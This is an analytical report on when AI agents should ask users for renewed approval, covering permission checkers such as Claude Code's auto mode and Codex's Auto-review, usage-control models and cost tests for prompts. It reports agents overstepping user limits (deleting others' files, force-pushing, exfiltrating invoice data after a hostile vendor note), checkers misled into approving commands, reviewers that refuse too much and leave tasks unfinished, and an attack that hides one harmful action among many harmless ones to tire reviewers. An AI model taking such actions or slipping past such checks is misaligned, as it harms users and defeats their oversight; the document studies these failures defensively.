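For agents, it may help more to show the user how a request relates to earlier steps in the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the invoice task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. An ordinary prompt would show nothing wrong, because the user has allowed both the tool and the recipient.

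They gave 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
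| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last design, the prompt for the invoice example states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer must compare this with the original limit. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated range includes zero. Stating it didn't help with violations that depended on a link across several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two designs.

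The clerk would probably do worse than this. Half the requests were unsafe, so people had reason to be suspicious, and 12 decisions are too few to tire anyone. At 33 seconds each, reading a hundred prompts a day carefully would also take 55 minutes, about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. Hossain and colleagues' design is therefore more practical for a few important requests than for every command.

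### Asking less often

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval requests, because the agent needs to ask only when a command would go outside the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The reduction depends on the settings, because Claude Code also has a sandbox mode that keeps the regular prompts.

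At that rate, a session with 60 prompts would have about ten. Fewer prompts alone would not make people reliable reviewers, since Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The sandbox helps mainly by limiting the damage a wrong answer can do inside the boundary. It also changes what people are still asked to decide, since a request to go outside the limits is a request for more authority.

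### Requests for wider authority

No published experiment seems to have tested how well people judge such requests, which is the most important gap in the evidence on re-approval. The studies above tested whether someone will approve a single command, install an app or visit a website. At step 3 of the invoice task, the clerk has to decide whether the agent may send email at all, which means imagining messages that the agent hasn't written yet. A mistake about a grant can affect everything the agent does until the grant ends, rather than just one command. The tests of ToolFence and Trident involved wider grants, but ToolFence's used a model as the reviewer and Trident's had no real users.

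The nearest evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which studied rules that people set in advance. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action separately. A second group saw only the actions that a model passed on, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

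The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, people in this group approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the second. Some of this difference arises because the count leaves out anyone who had chosen "never". But even with the automatic refusals included, the third group blocked only about 40% of these actions, compared with 60% in the first group. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test this. The comparison is also slightly weaker than a fully randomized one, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the third group alone.

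An approval in this study was not necessarily a mistake. One of the seven actions was buying travel insurance for $12, which some people may have wanted. But the command in Anthropic's test was dangerous whatever the testers wanted, so approving it was a mistake.

People may take a request for wider authority more seriously than an ordinary command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent administrator access. But people often describe themselves as more careful than they are, and the number of Claude Code users with a standing rule for Python suggests that many don't recognize a broad grant when they make one. They may also judge the agent's record more than the request. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users became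 significantly less willing to grant access after the agent made a mistake. If the reverse also holds, users would approve a request more readily after an hour of good work, even if a hostile email had prompted it.

A direct test could ask one group to approve an agent's request for a single email and another group to approve the same request for all email until the task ends. It could measure whether people refuse the broader request more often and whether they can say afterward what they agreed to. The second measure matters because few of the research designs surveyed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) let users edit or revoke a permission after granting it.

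### What only the user knows

Wang and colleagues at UCLA argue that people are still indispensable, because only the user knows what they meant. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what a checker would need to know, and a better model can't recover information that nobody gave it. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate a model that checks it, and that a rule written by the user is more reliable than a model's guess about what the user would want. They concede that approval as it works now is "broken" and turns users into "OK-button machines", but they want to improve how users are asked rather than reduce their role.

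They also point out that none of the 21 products they surveyed in April 2026 relied on a model alone to judge whether actions matched the user's intent. This part of the argument became dated four months later, when Anthropic made review by a model the default for many of its users, with people as a fallback.

Google's new browser warning, which they cite as evidence that better design can fix human review, worked by steering people toward an answer that Google already knew. Most of those people still didn't understand the threat. Nobody can design a prompt that steers the clerk toward an answer only the clerk knows. A more relevant result in their paper is that, on software tasks with missing details, agents that could ask the user questions succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that couldn't.

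A person can also know the answer without paying attention to the question. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' private knowledge didn't help, because the command was dangerous whatever they intended. A model has its greatest advantage over a person in decisions like this. In the invoice task, checking an outgoing message for bank details doesn't require the clerk. But if the company is in a dispute with one of the twelve suppliers and the clerk never mentioned it, only the clerk can know that the agent shouldn't write to that supplier.

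## Can a model decide whether an earlier approval still applies?

A permission checker has to work out what the user agreed to from the text that the harness gives it. Wang and colleagues found no product with such a check in April 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) had introduced one as a preview for the Team plan on 24 March, so Wang and colleagues may have left out previews. The feature became available to all users on 10 July.

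On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, it began doing the same in most other Claude apps on those plans. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up something to approve it.

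### How auto mode reviews a call

Most calls never reach the checker. Claude Code goes through these steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. It applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in its working directory. The exceptions include files that hold the agent's own configuration.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

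The checker works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs; otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage adds little time overall. Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, does the same, and its documentation, *Auto Mode*, says the first stage takes about 0.3 seconds.

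The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the checker to a bad decision, for instance if they included a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes the tool results because hostile text usually arrives through them.

Anthropic also tested the checker with other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it do worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

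Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. Without the tool results, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it.

Under its instructions, the checker must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as approval. The checker must also judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker should assess the script.

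The agent can try another approach after a block, but if the checker blocks three calls in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and a person has to answer the next prompt. Approving that action turns auto mode back on. Anthropic explained in September that an allowed call resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. An unattended run has nobody to answer the prompt, so the March version ended the process at either limit. Claude Code now refuses the call and lets the agent continue. This suits a long overnight job, but it also gives an agent pushing toward a bad outcome more attempts.

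### Setting broad rules aside

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule for all shell commands or for any Python script. Otherwise, calls that run such code would match a rule at the first step and skip the checker. Claude Code restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode.

Products rarely narrow earlier permissions without the user having to remember them, as this one does. A developer who clicked "always allow" for Python in manual mode was trying to avoid prompts. Auto mode shows few prompts anyway, so the developer loses little when the rule lapses.

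Narrow rules stay in force, and some allow more than they appear to. For example, a rule permitting `npm test` can let the agent write code and then run it without review, as with the test-fixing agent in the first section. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

### When an old consent seems to cover a new action

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the checker on three sets of examples. The first contained ordinary calls from its own employees' sessions. The second contained real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward. The third contained synthetic attempts to leak data.

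| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also lets through dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

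In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as deleting something or force-pushing, which means overwriting the shared history of a project's code. But it wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the checker took this to cover a force-push. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

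This is the central error for re-approval. Suppose the clerk in the invoice task approves an email asking a supplier for an order number. An hour later, the agent is about to email the same supplier a payment schedule containing the company's bank details. A checker can detect the bank details and still allow the message because it treats the clerk's earlier "yes" as permission to write to this supplier. In the terms of the first section, it has judged *E*, the effects of the action, correctly but overestimated *A*, what the clerk agreed to.

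Reasoning may make this worse. About three fifths of the misses arose in the second stage, where the model looks for good reasons to allow a call and can mistake an old approval for one.

Anthropic's current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, for example, because it doesn't name the branch that would be overwritten. The approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing one. Some blocks remain whatever the user says. Anthropic designed the checker never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, for instance, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

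Later tests don't show whether the error has become rarer. Anthropic's comparison with human testers used commands that were dangerous whatever the user had agreed to, so it didn't test whether the checker could judge what an approval covered. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve the checker. The checker's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved checker caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement seems to carry over to new attacks, but it is weak evidence that the checker has become better at catching an honest agent that applies an earlier approval too broadly.

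### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar checker for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. It reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, such as a command that needs to run outside the sandbox. It doesn't expand the sandbox or grant any standing permission. According to OpenAI, the user was still the default reviewer in May, and developers had to opt in to Auto-review.

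*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. In the other three cases it stopped and asked the user, who would have been asked about all 720 actions without the reviewer.

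The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks what users would allow. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because people approve almost everything. In synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run code or send data out. The 90.3% is hard to compare with the 83% that auto mode caught in March, because OpenAI used invented incidents and Anthropic used real ones.

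Unlike auto mode's checker, the reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible updates, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn, Codex interrupts the agent. A user can overrule a refusal, but OpenAI limits this to one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer also checks the retry. It sees the user's decision but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

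Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it never checks what an agent does inside the sandbox. A developer who set the sandbox boundary too wide at the start has therefore given an approval that Auto-review will never re-examine.

### When nobody stated the limits

Sometimes the user hasn't stated any limit for a checker to find. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters. The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change.

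In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved the proposal.

The three agents proposed 143 unauthorized actions. In the original runs, the checkers approved 54% of them in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also blocked some authorized actions, and no checker blocked unauthorized actions at a significantly higher rate than authorized ones. But 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke a rule that did not appear in the user's request or any earlier tool result. A careful person with the same information would probably have approved many of them too.

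Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to Alex, in the development environment, for one component. They submitted the same recorded actions to the checkers again, with and without the sentence:

| Product | Unauthorized actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
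|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

False blocks and wrongly allowed actions both fell. Reducing one usually increases the other, as auto mode's two stages show, but the added sentence gave the checker a reason to allow the authorized actions as well as a reason to block the rest. The evidence is weakest for the drop in Codex's false blocks, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

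Using a stronger model to check calls did not make up for the missing sentence. With the original requests, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever a call reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks a call when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

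More information about the target helped only once the limits were clear. The researchers gave nine models, in ten settings, the same checking procedure and varied what they could see:

| What the checker received | Unauthorized actions approved, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool results as well | 62% | 2% |
| The target's current details, such as its owner, as well | 59% | 1% |

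A checker needs to know both the limits on what the agent may do and the results of the agent's earlier tool calls. Seeing that a file belongs to someone else doesn't help unless the checker also knows that ownership matters. The limits alone may not be enough either, because a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier lookup. Checkers that were given the limits but not the results missed 60% of unauthorized job cancellations, compared with 4% when they were given both.

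This is an argument for letting checkers see tool results, which the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't. But Yang and colleagues didn't test results containing hostile text, the danger Anthropic wanted to avoid. In a Trajectory Labs test commissioned by Anthropic, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and none succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with auto mode. But the agents' own models also differed, so the test can't show whether checkers should read tool results. As a compromise, Claude Code already lets a developer's own program attach a note to a tool result for the checker. The note could name the job's owner and leave out everything else in the result.

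A checker can also detect that consent is missing and still approve the action. Codex's reviewer rates an action's authorization and its risk separately. In one run where the user had stated limits, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorized actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or limited. This is a flaw in how Codex combines the two ratings, because the user's limits still apply when the harm is small.

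*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues for reporting such judgments separately from rule checks, because a system can confirm afterward whether a call broke a rule or exceeded a budget, but can never fully confirm what a person wanted. It proposes a pass or fail for the rules, alongside an estimate of intent that is clearly labeled as uncertain.

Seeing the intent behind an action can also make a reviewer too cautious. In *Intent Contracts* (2026), a reviewer that saw the intent allowed unauthorized actions in 2 of 96 cases, compared with 10 of 96 for a reviewer that didn't. But it also left 87 tasks unfinished instead of 76, and part of the reduction in unauthorized actions came from doing less.

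In the study by Yang and colleagues, stated limits instead increased task completion, probably because the agents could read them too. When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an unauthorized action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

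These are large improvements, but the conditions were ideal. The researchers derived the sentences from the answer key, so every limit was correct and complete, and the benchmark's requests are deliberately vague. They didn't test partial or mistaken limits, which are what most users would write. The clerk might say that the agent may email only suppliers on file, only about missing order numbers, and without attachments. The clerk would then have written down much of *A* for the first time, but would still have omitted the disputed supplier if they didn't think of the dispute.

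### Limits that drop out of the conversation

Even a limit that the user stated can be lost during a long task. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness shortens it, usually by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic calls this compaction. It warns that auto mode's checker can lose a limit if compaction removes the message containing it, because the checker keeps no separate record of the user's limits.

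If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the checker blocks deployments until the user lifts that limit in a later message. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the review has happened.

Compaction can widen what an agent may do without anyone granting new permission. If a developer says "don't push" and compaction later removes that message, there is no longer a reason for the checker to block a push, because auto mode lets an agent push to most branches of its project by default. The developer sees no prompt. Losing an old approval is less serious, because the checker would then block an action the user had already allowed, and the user could approve it again. Anthropic gives no figure for how often compaction widens permissions in this way.

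OpenAI describes the input to Codex's reviewer as a compact transcript of retained conversation items, so the same loss seems possible there.

A deny rule survives compaction. An organization should put it in administrator-controlled settings because, according to Anthropic, a developer's own exceptions can override the softer blocks an administrator gives the checker. However, a deny rule can't express every limit. It can forbid pushing altogether, but it can't forbid pushing only until the developer has reviewed the code.

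Another option is CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the checker also reads. A limit written there should survive compaction, because the file isn't part of the conversation. The clerk could record the disputed supplier there, but the checker would still have to interpret the instruction correctly each time. Someone would also have to delete the instruction when the dispute ended.

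## Which changes should require a new approval?

If the clerk approves an email to a supplier at nine and a dispute with that supplier starts at ten, while the agent is still working, the approval is out of date even though nobody has added a tool or widened a permission. Conventional access control handles this poorly, because it checks a right before access begins and then lets the access continue. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposes treating authorization as a decision that a system can keep making for as long as the access lasts.

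### A decision that continues during use

Their model, UCON (short for usage control), has three parts. Authorizations compare attributes of the user and the resource, such as a person's security clearance and a document's label. Obligations are things the user has to do, such as filling in a form before reading a company's report. Conditions are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. A system can check each of these before access, during it, or both, and can end access when a check fails.

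Using something can also change the attributes. If a listener has prepaid for an hour of music, the system reduces the credit as the music plays, so the listener can't play more than an hour.

The invoice agent's permission to send email could work the same way. Before each message, the harness would check how many of the twelve emails remain, whether the supplier is in a dispute, and whether the mail system is under attack. The clerk would get a new request only if a check failed. The harness would still need a source of information about disputes, such as a list that the legal department keeps up to date.

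Telling the agent to keep track of this itself is risky. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), an agent's instructions allowed it to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. In 36 runs where something changed partway through, a GPT model completed 25 unauthorized actions. When it had a tool for looking up the current status, it checked in 34 of the runs and completed two unauthorized actions. The model mostly complied once it checked, but a harness that ran the check itself wouldn't rely on the model to do it.

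Most changes in the facts don't affect an approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates changes that could affect what an agent may do from the smaller number that actually do. The system recalculates the agent's authority whenever a change could affect it, but gives that authority a new version number only if the change actually does.

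The version number prevents an approval from being used if it goes out of date while an action is waiting. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, which creates version 42. The program that submits orders then rejects the order, which needs a new authorization. An email that the clerk approved at nine could carry a version number too, and the mail tool would block it after the dispute began. Shajari has tested the design only with a simulated broker.

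### The AGAC test: the plan first, then every call

In UCON, Park and Sandhu assumed that someone requests access and the system decides whether to allow it. An agent also chooses what to request, and it can change that choice partway through the task. Wei and Xiong extend UCON to this case in a model called AGAC, for agentic access control. Before the work starts, a person or organization issues a grant that lists effects, such as "send this summary to Alice", instead of tools.

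Let *π* be the agent's plan, *γ* the grant, and *σ* a record of what has happened so far. *C*ᵧ is the set of effects that the grant allows. For each call *c*, *κ*(*c*) is the set of effects that the call could have, according to a signed description of the tool. *Ê*(*π*) is the union of these sets over all the calls in the plan. The test is

Permit(*π*, *γ*, *σ*) ⟺ *Ê*(*π*) ⊆ *C*ᵧ ∧ (*κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*ᵧ for every call *c* in *π*) ∧ *O* ∧ *F* ∧ *R*.

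*O* means that the agent has met the grant's obligations, such as getting a manager's review. *F* means that data goes only where its labels allow. *R* means that the task's budget has enough left for the action and the system has reserved that amount. The work may go ahead if the whole plan and each call fit within the grant and all three of these conditions hold.

A plan fits inside the grant exactly when all its calls do, but the first two parts are not redundant because the system applies them at different times. It tests the plan when it issues the grant and again whenever the agent revises the plan. It tests each call just before the call runs, using the description of the tool's current version, because by then the plan may be out of date and the tool may have changed.

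In the invoice task, the first plan is to read four kinds of document and fill in a spreadsheet, which fits within *C*ᵧ. At 9:40 the agent finds an invoice without an order number and adds a step to email the supplier a question. *C*ᵧ doesn't include that action, so the revised plan doesn't fit. Wei and Xiong would have the system look for another plan before asking the clerk, and the agent might find the order number in a contract. If no adequate plan fits, Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system could ask for a narrow expansion, ask the user to clarify the goal, or accept a less complete result, for example by marking that invoice as incomplete.

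Under this test, adding a tool does not by itself require a new approval. The orchestrator can add web fetch at step 1 without asking the clerk, who hears about it only if the agent plans to use it or tries to call it. This avoids prompting the clerk about tools the agent never uses.

The hardest assumption is that the descriptions are complete. If Effects(*c*) is what a call really does, the guarantee requires

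Effects(*c*) ⊆ *κ*(*c*).

It follows that no effect falls outside the grant, since Effects(*c*) ⊆ *κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*ᵧ. But if the description leaves something out, the guarantee fails without any warning. AGAC ties each description to a version of the tool and refuses calls to any other version. When the delivery company releases version 4 of its tracking tool, the harness blocks the tool until someone signs a new description, and then compares that description with the grant. This doesn't help if the company changes its code but still reports version 3.

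General-purpose tools raise a different problem, because a full description of "run a Python program" would include nearly everything the machine can do. Either the call would fail the test or the clerk would have to grant all of it. AGAC is therefore much better suited to tools with narrow, well-understood effects, such as sending one message to a named recipient, than to a coding agent's shell.

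Even with perfect descriptions, a broad permission leaves some choices open to manipulation. If the clerk allows email to any supplier on file, malicious instructions in an invoice can't add a new recipient, but they can still influence which supplier the agent emails.

### Six rules applied to the invoice task

Simpler rules are easier to implement. The table applies six of them to the invoice task, assuming that the clerk agrees to each request and that the subagent gets only the web access the main agent already has. In the third rule, the risky combination is the lethal trifecta.

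| When the harness asks | Step 1: web fetch | Step 2: subagent | Step 3: email | What can go wrong without a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every change | Asks | Asks | Asks | Misuse of a tool the clerk has already approved |
| When a change falls outside the original grant | Asks | Doesn't ask | Asks | Misuse within the grant; changes to the agent itself |
| When a risky combination becomes complete | Asks | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | A second way to send data out; honest mistakes |
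| When a call crosses the sandbox boundary | At the first page request, if the sandbox covers the tool | Doesn't ask | At the first message, if the sandbox covers the tool | Anything done by tools outside the sandbox; damage inside it |
| After 30 minutes or 50 actions | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence | Anything between two requests |
| Never; it refuses gains, and more authority needs a new session | Refuses | Allows it, without web access | Refuses | Misuse of whatever the first grant included |

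Asking the clerk to approve every change gives them the most information but also wastes the most of their attention. The request at step 2 concerns a subagent that can't open company files, and a long coding session might involve dozens of similar requests. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe an extreme version in which an approval lapses if any byte of the agent's state changes. Many harmless changes would then require a new approval.

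The second rule is the subset rule from capability systems, so it works only as well as the original grant does. It also doesn't cover changes to the agent itself. An administrator might switch the agent to a different model, or the agent might save a line from a hostile invoice in its long-term memory and treat it as an instruction next week. Its permissions stay the same in both cases. Zhang and Zhang therefore attach a list of permitted changes to each grant. Any other change suspends the grant, even if everything the agent can do is still within the grant's limits. The list can also cover phases of the task, so that moving from checking invoices to paying them would need a new approval even if the tools stayed the same. They haven't yet measured how often such a list would interrupt useful work.

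A trigger based on risky combinations produces only one request, when an outsider could first get the agent to leak the bank details. Asking whenever the number of routes rises would also catch step 3, but it would produce more requests. Few existing systems help with either approach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified limiting the combined effect of separately permitted actions as one of the field's main unresolved gaps.

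The operating system can enforce the sandbox rule without information about the task. But the rule might not cover web fetch or email if MCP servers provided them, because Codex runs MCP tools outside its sandbox.

A timer is the weakest of the six for this task, but it can be a fallback for facts that nobody monitors, such as whether the clerk still wants the work done.

Refusing all new tools and permissions during a task protects the bank details best. When the agent needs a supplier's website, the clerk starts a second session with web access but without the bank details, and passes on only what that session requires. But the clerk has to divide the work, and the agent loses its working context each time. People who find this tedious will give the agent broader permissions at the start of the next task.

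None of these rules would trigger an approval request when the agent attaches the bank details to an email after step 3, because the agent is using a permission the clerk has already given and its authority doesn't change. The same is true of an agent that finds a working token in a file. A rule about changes therefore needs a second check on the actions themselves, which the call test in AGAC provides.

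### What a request is worth

Even a rule that picks out the right changes can produce more requests than they are worth. A simple cost test helps to compare them. Let *p* be the chance that a change leads to harm, *L* the loss if it does, *q* the chance that the reviewer catches the problem, and *k* the cost of asking, including the delay. If the harness stays silent and lets the change through, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *k*. Asking is better when

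*p* × *L* × *q* > *k*.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Asking the clerk for approval costs $2 of their time. An attentive clerk catches 60% of harmful changes and a tired one catches 5%, which is about the rate for Anthropic's testers late in a session.

| Change | Chance of harm | Loss | Expected loss | Loss avoided by asking an attentive clerk | Loss avoided by asking a tired clerk |
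|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10.00 | $6.00 | $0.50 |
| Subagent for portals | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.005 |
| Email sending | 1 in 500 | $10,000 | $20.00 | $12.00 | $1.00 |

The harness should ask an attentive clerk about web fetch and email, but not about the subagent. It shouldn't ask a tired clerk about any of the three, because the benefit of each request would be less than its $2 cost.

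Asking a tired clerk for approval would do little to reduce the $20 expected loss from email, but the harness still shouldn't automatically let the agent send email unchecked. If email would save the company less than $20 of work, the harness should refuse it. Otherwise, a different check may be worth more. A permission checker that costs one cent and catches 80% of harmful changes would avoid $16 of the loss, and by the same arithmetic it would be worth using even for the subagent.

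The test leaves out the cost of wrong refusals. If the clerk refuses one harmless request in ten and each refusal wastes $15 of useful work, asking costs about $1.50 more on average. That doesn't change the result for an attentive clerk, but it could for a checker that refuses too many harmless requests.

It also treats each request as if it came alone, although every request uses some of the attention the others need. Suppose the clerk gets ten requests a day like the one about email, each with an expected loss of $20, and catches 60% of the harmful ones. This avoids 10 × $20 × 0.6 = $120 of losses a day. If the harness adds 40 routine requests like the one about the subagent, and each lowers the catch rate for all requests by one percentage point, the rate falls to 20%.

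| | Ten important requests | With 40 routine requests added |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Loss avoided on the important requests | $120 | $40 |
| Loss avoided on the routine requests | None | $0.80 |
| Cost of asking | $20 | $100 |

The routine requests avoid 80 cents of losses and make the important ones $80 less effective, before counting the clerk's time. If one more request lowers the catch rate by *d*, and *W* is the total expected loss behind the other requests, the corrected test is

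*p* × *L* × *q* > *k* + *d* × *W*.

With *d* = 0.01 and *W* = $200, each extra request costs another $2, which doubles its price.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent. A guard scored each action for risk and sent the riskier ones to a reviewer. When the simulation ignored fatigue, the best policy was to send almost everything. Turan then modeled a reviewer who made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, but whose reliability fell by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. At the best setting, the guard sent 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

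Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. No real reviewers took part. Both rates are also high because many actions were deliberately hard to classify. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a guard that asks about nearly everything, by hiding one harmful action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the simulated attack succeeded 40% of the time. With a guard that asked about fewer routine actions, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

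The weakest part of the cost test is its inputs, so it is more reliable for ranking requests than for deciding close cases. Nobody knows how likely adding an email tool is to cause harm, and the likelihood depends on whether someone is trying to exploit the tool. People may not even agree on which actions are risky. When Turan had a model label the 125 actions in three different roles, it called 45 safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role.

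### Between silence and a full stop

The harness can do several things besides asking for approval or staying silent. The simplest is to record the change, which prevents nothing on its own but lets someone reconstruct the change later. This is enough when an agent loses a tool, or loads one from a catalog the clerk has already approved.

With a notification, the clerk learns about a change while the agent keeps working. This suits the subagent at step 2, because the clerk can stop the subagent if something seems wrong, and little can happen in the meantime. A notification about an email would arrive too late to stop it from being sent.

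The most common test for moving to a stronger response is whether someone can undo the result. Wei and Xiong sort effects into reads, changes that are reversible at a cost, and irreversible effects such as disclosures and payments. A standing grant can cover the first two, but the third needs fresh approval from a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also starts with reversibility, then considers how many others the action affects, how sure the agent is of what the user wants, what the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before.

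Reversibility is harder to judge than these lists suggest. The *Guide* lists a web search as reversible, although a search can send private data to an outside server. Reading the bank details changes nothing, but the agent could send them to someone if it later gains access to email. The harness has to classify an action by what it makes possible later as well as by its immediate effect.

A permission checker, the next step up, can examine every email under a grant the clerk has approved, which would take the clerk far too long. It can also decide which messages the clerk should see. It is better at checking an attachment for bank details than at deciding whether the clerk's permission covers a new kind of message, because it may interpret an old approval too broadly.

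The harness can also pause one branch of the work. If the agent needs to email a supplier about one invoice, the harness can hold that message while the agent checks the other invoices. The clerk can then answer several held requests together. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a similar situation, in which several agents need information from one person who is only occasionally available. Their model has separate penalties for notifying the person, for the answer and for the delay. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it can continue while the question waits. It can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it succeeds.

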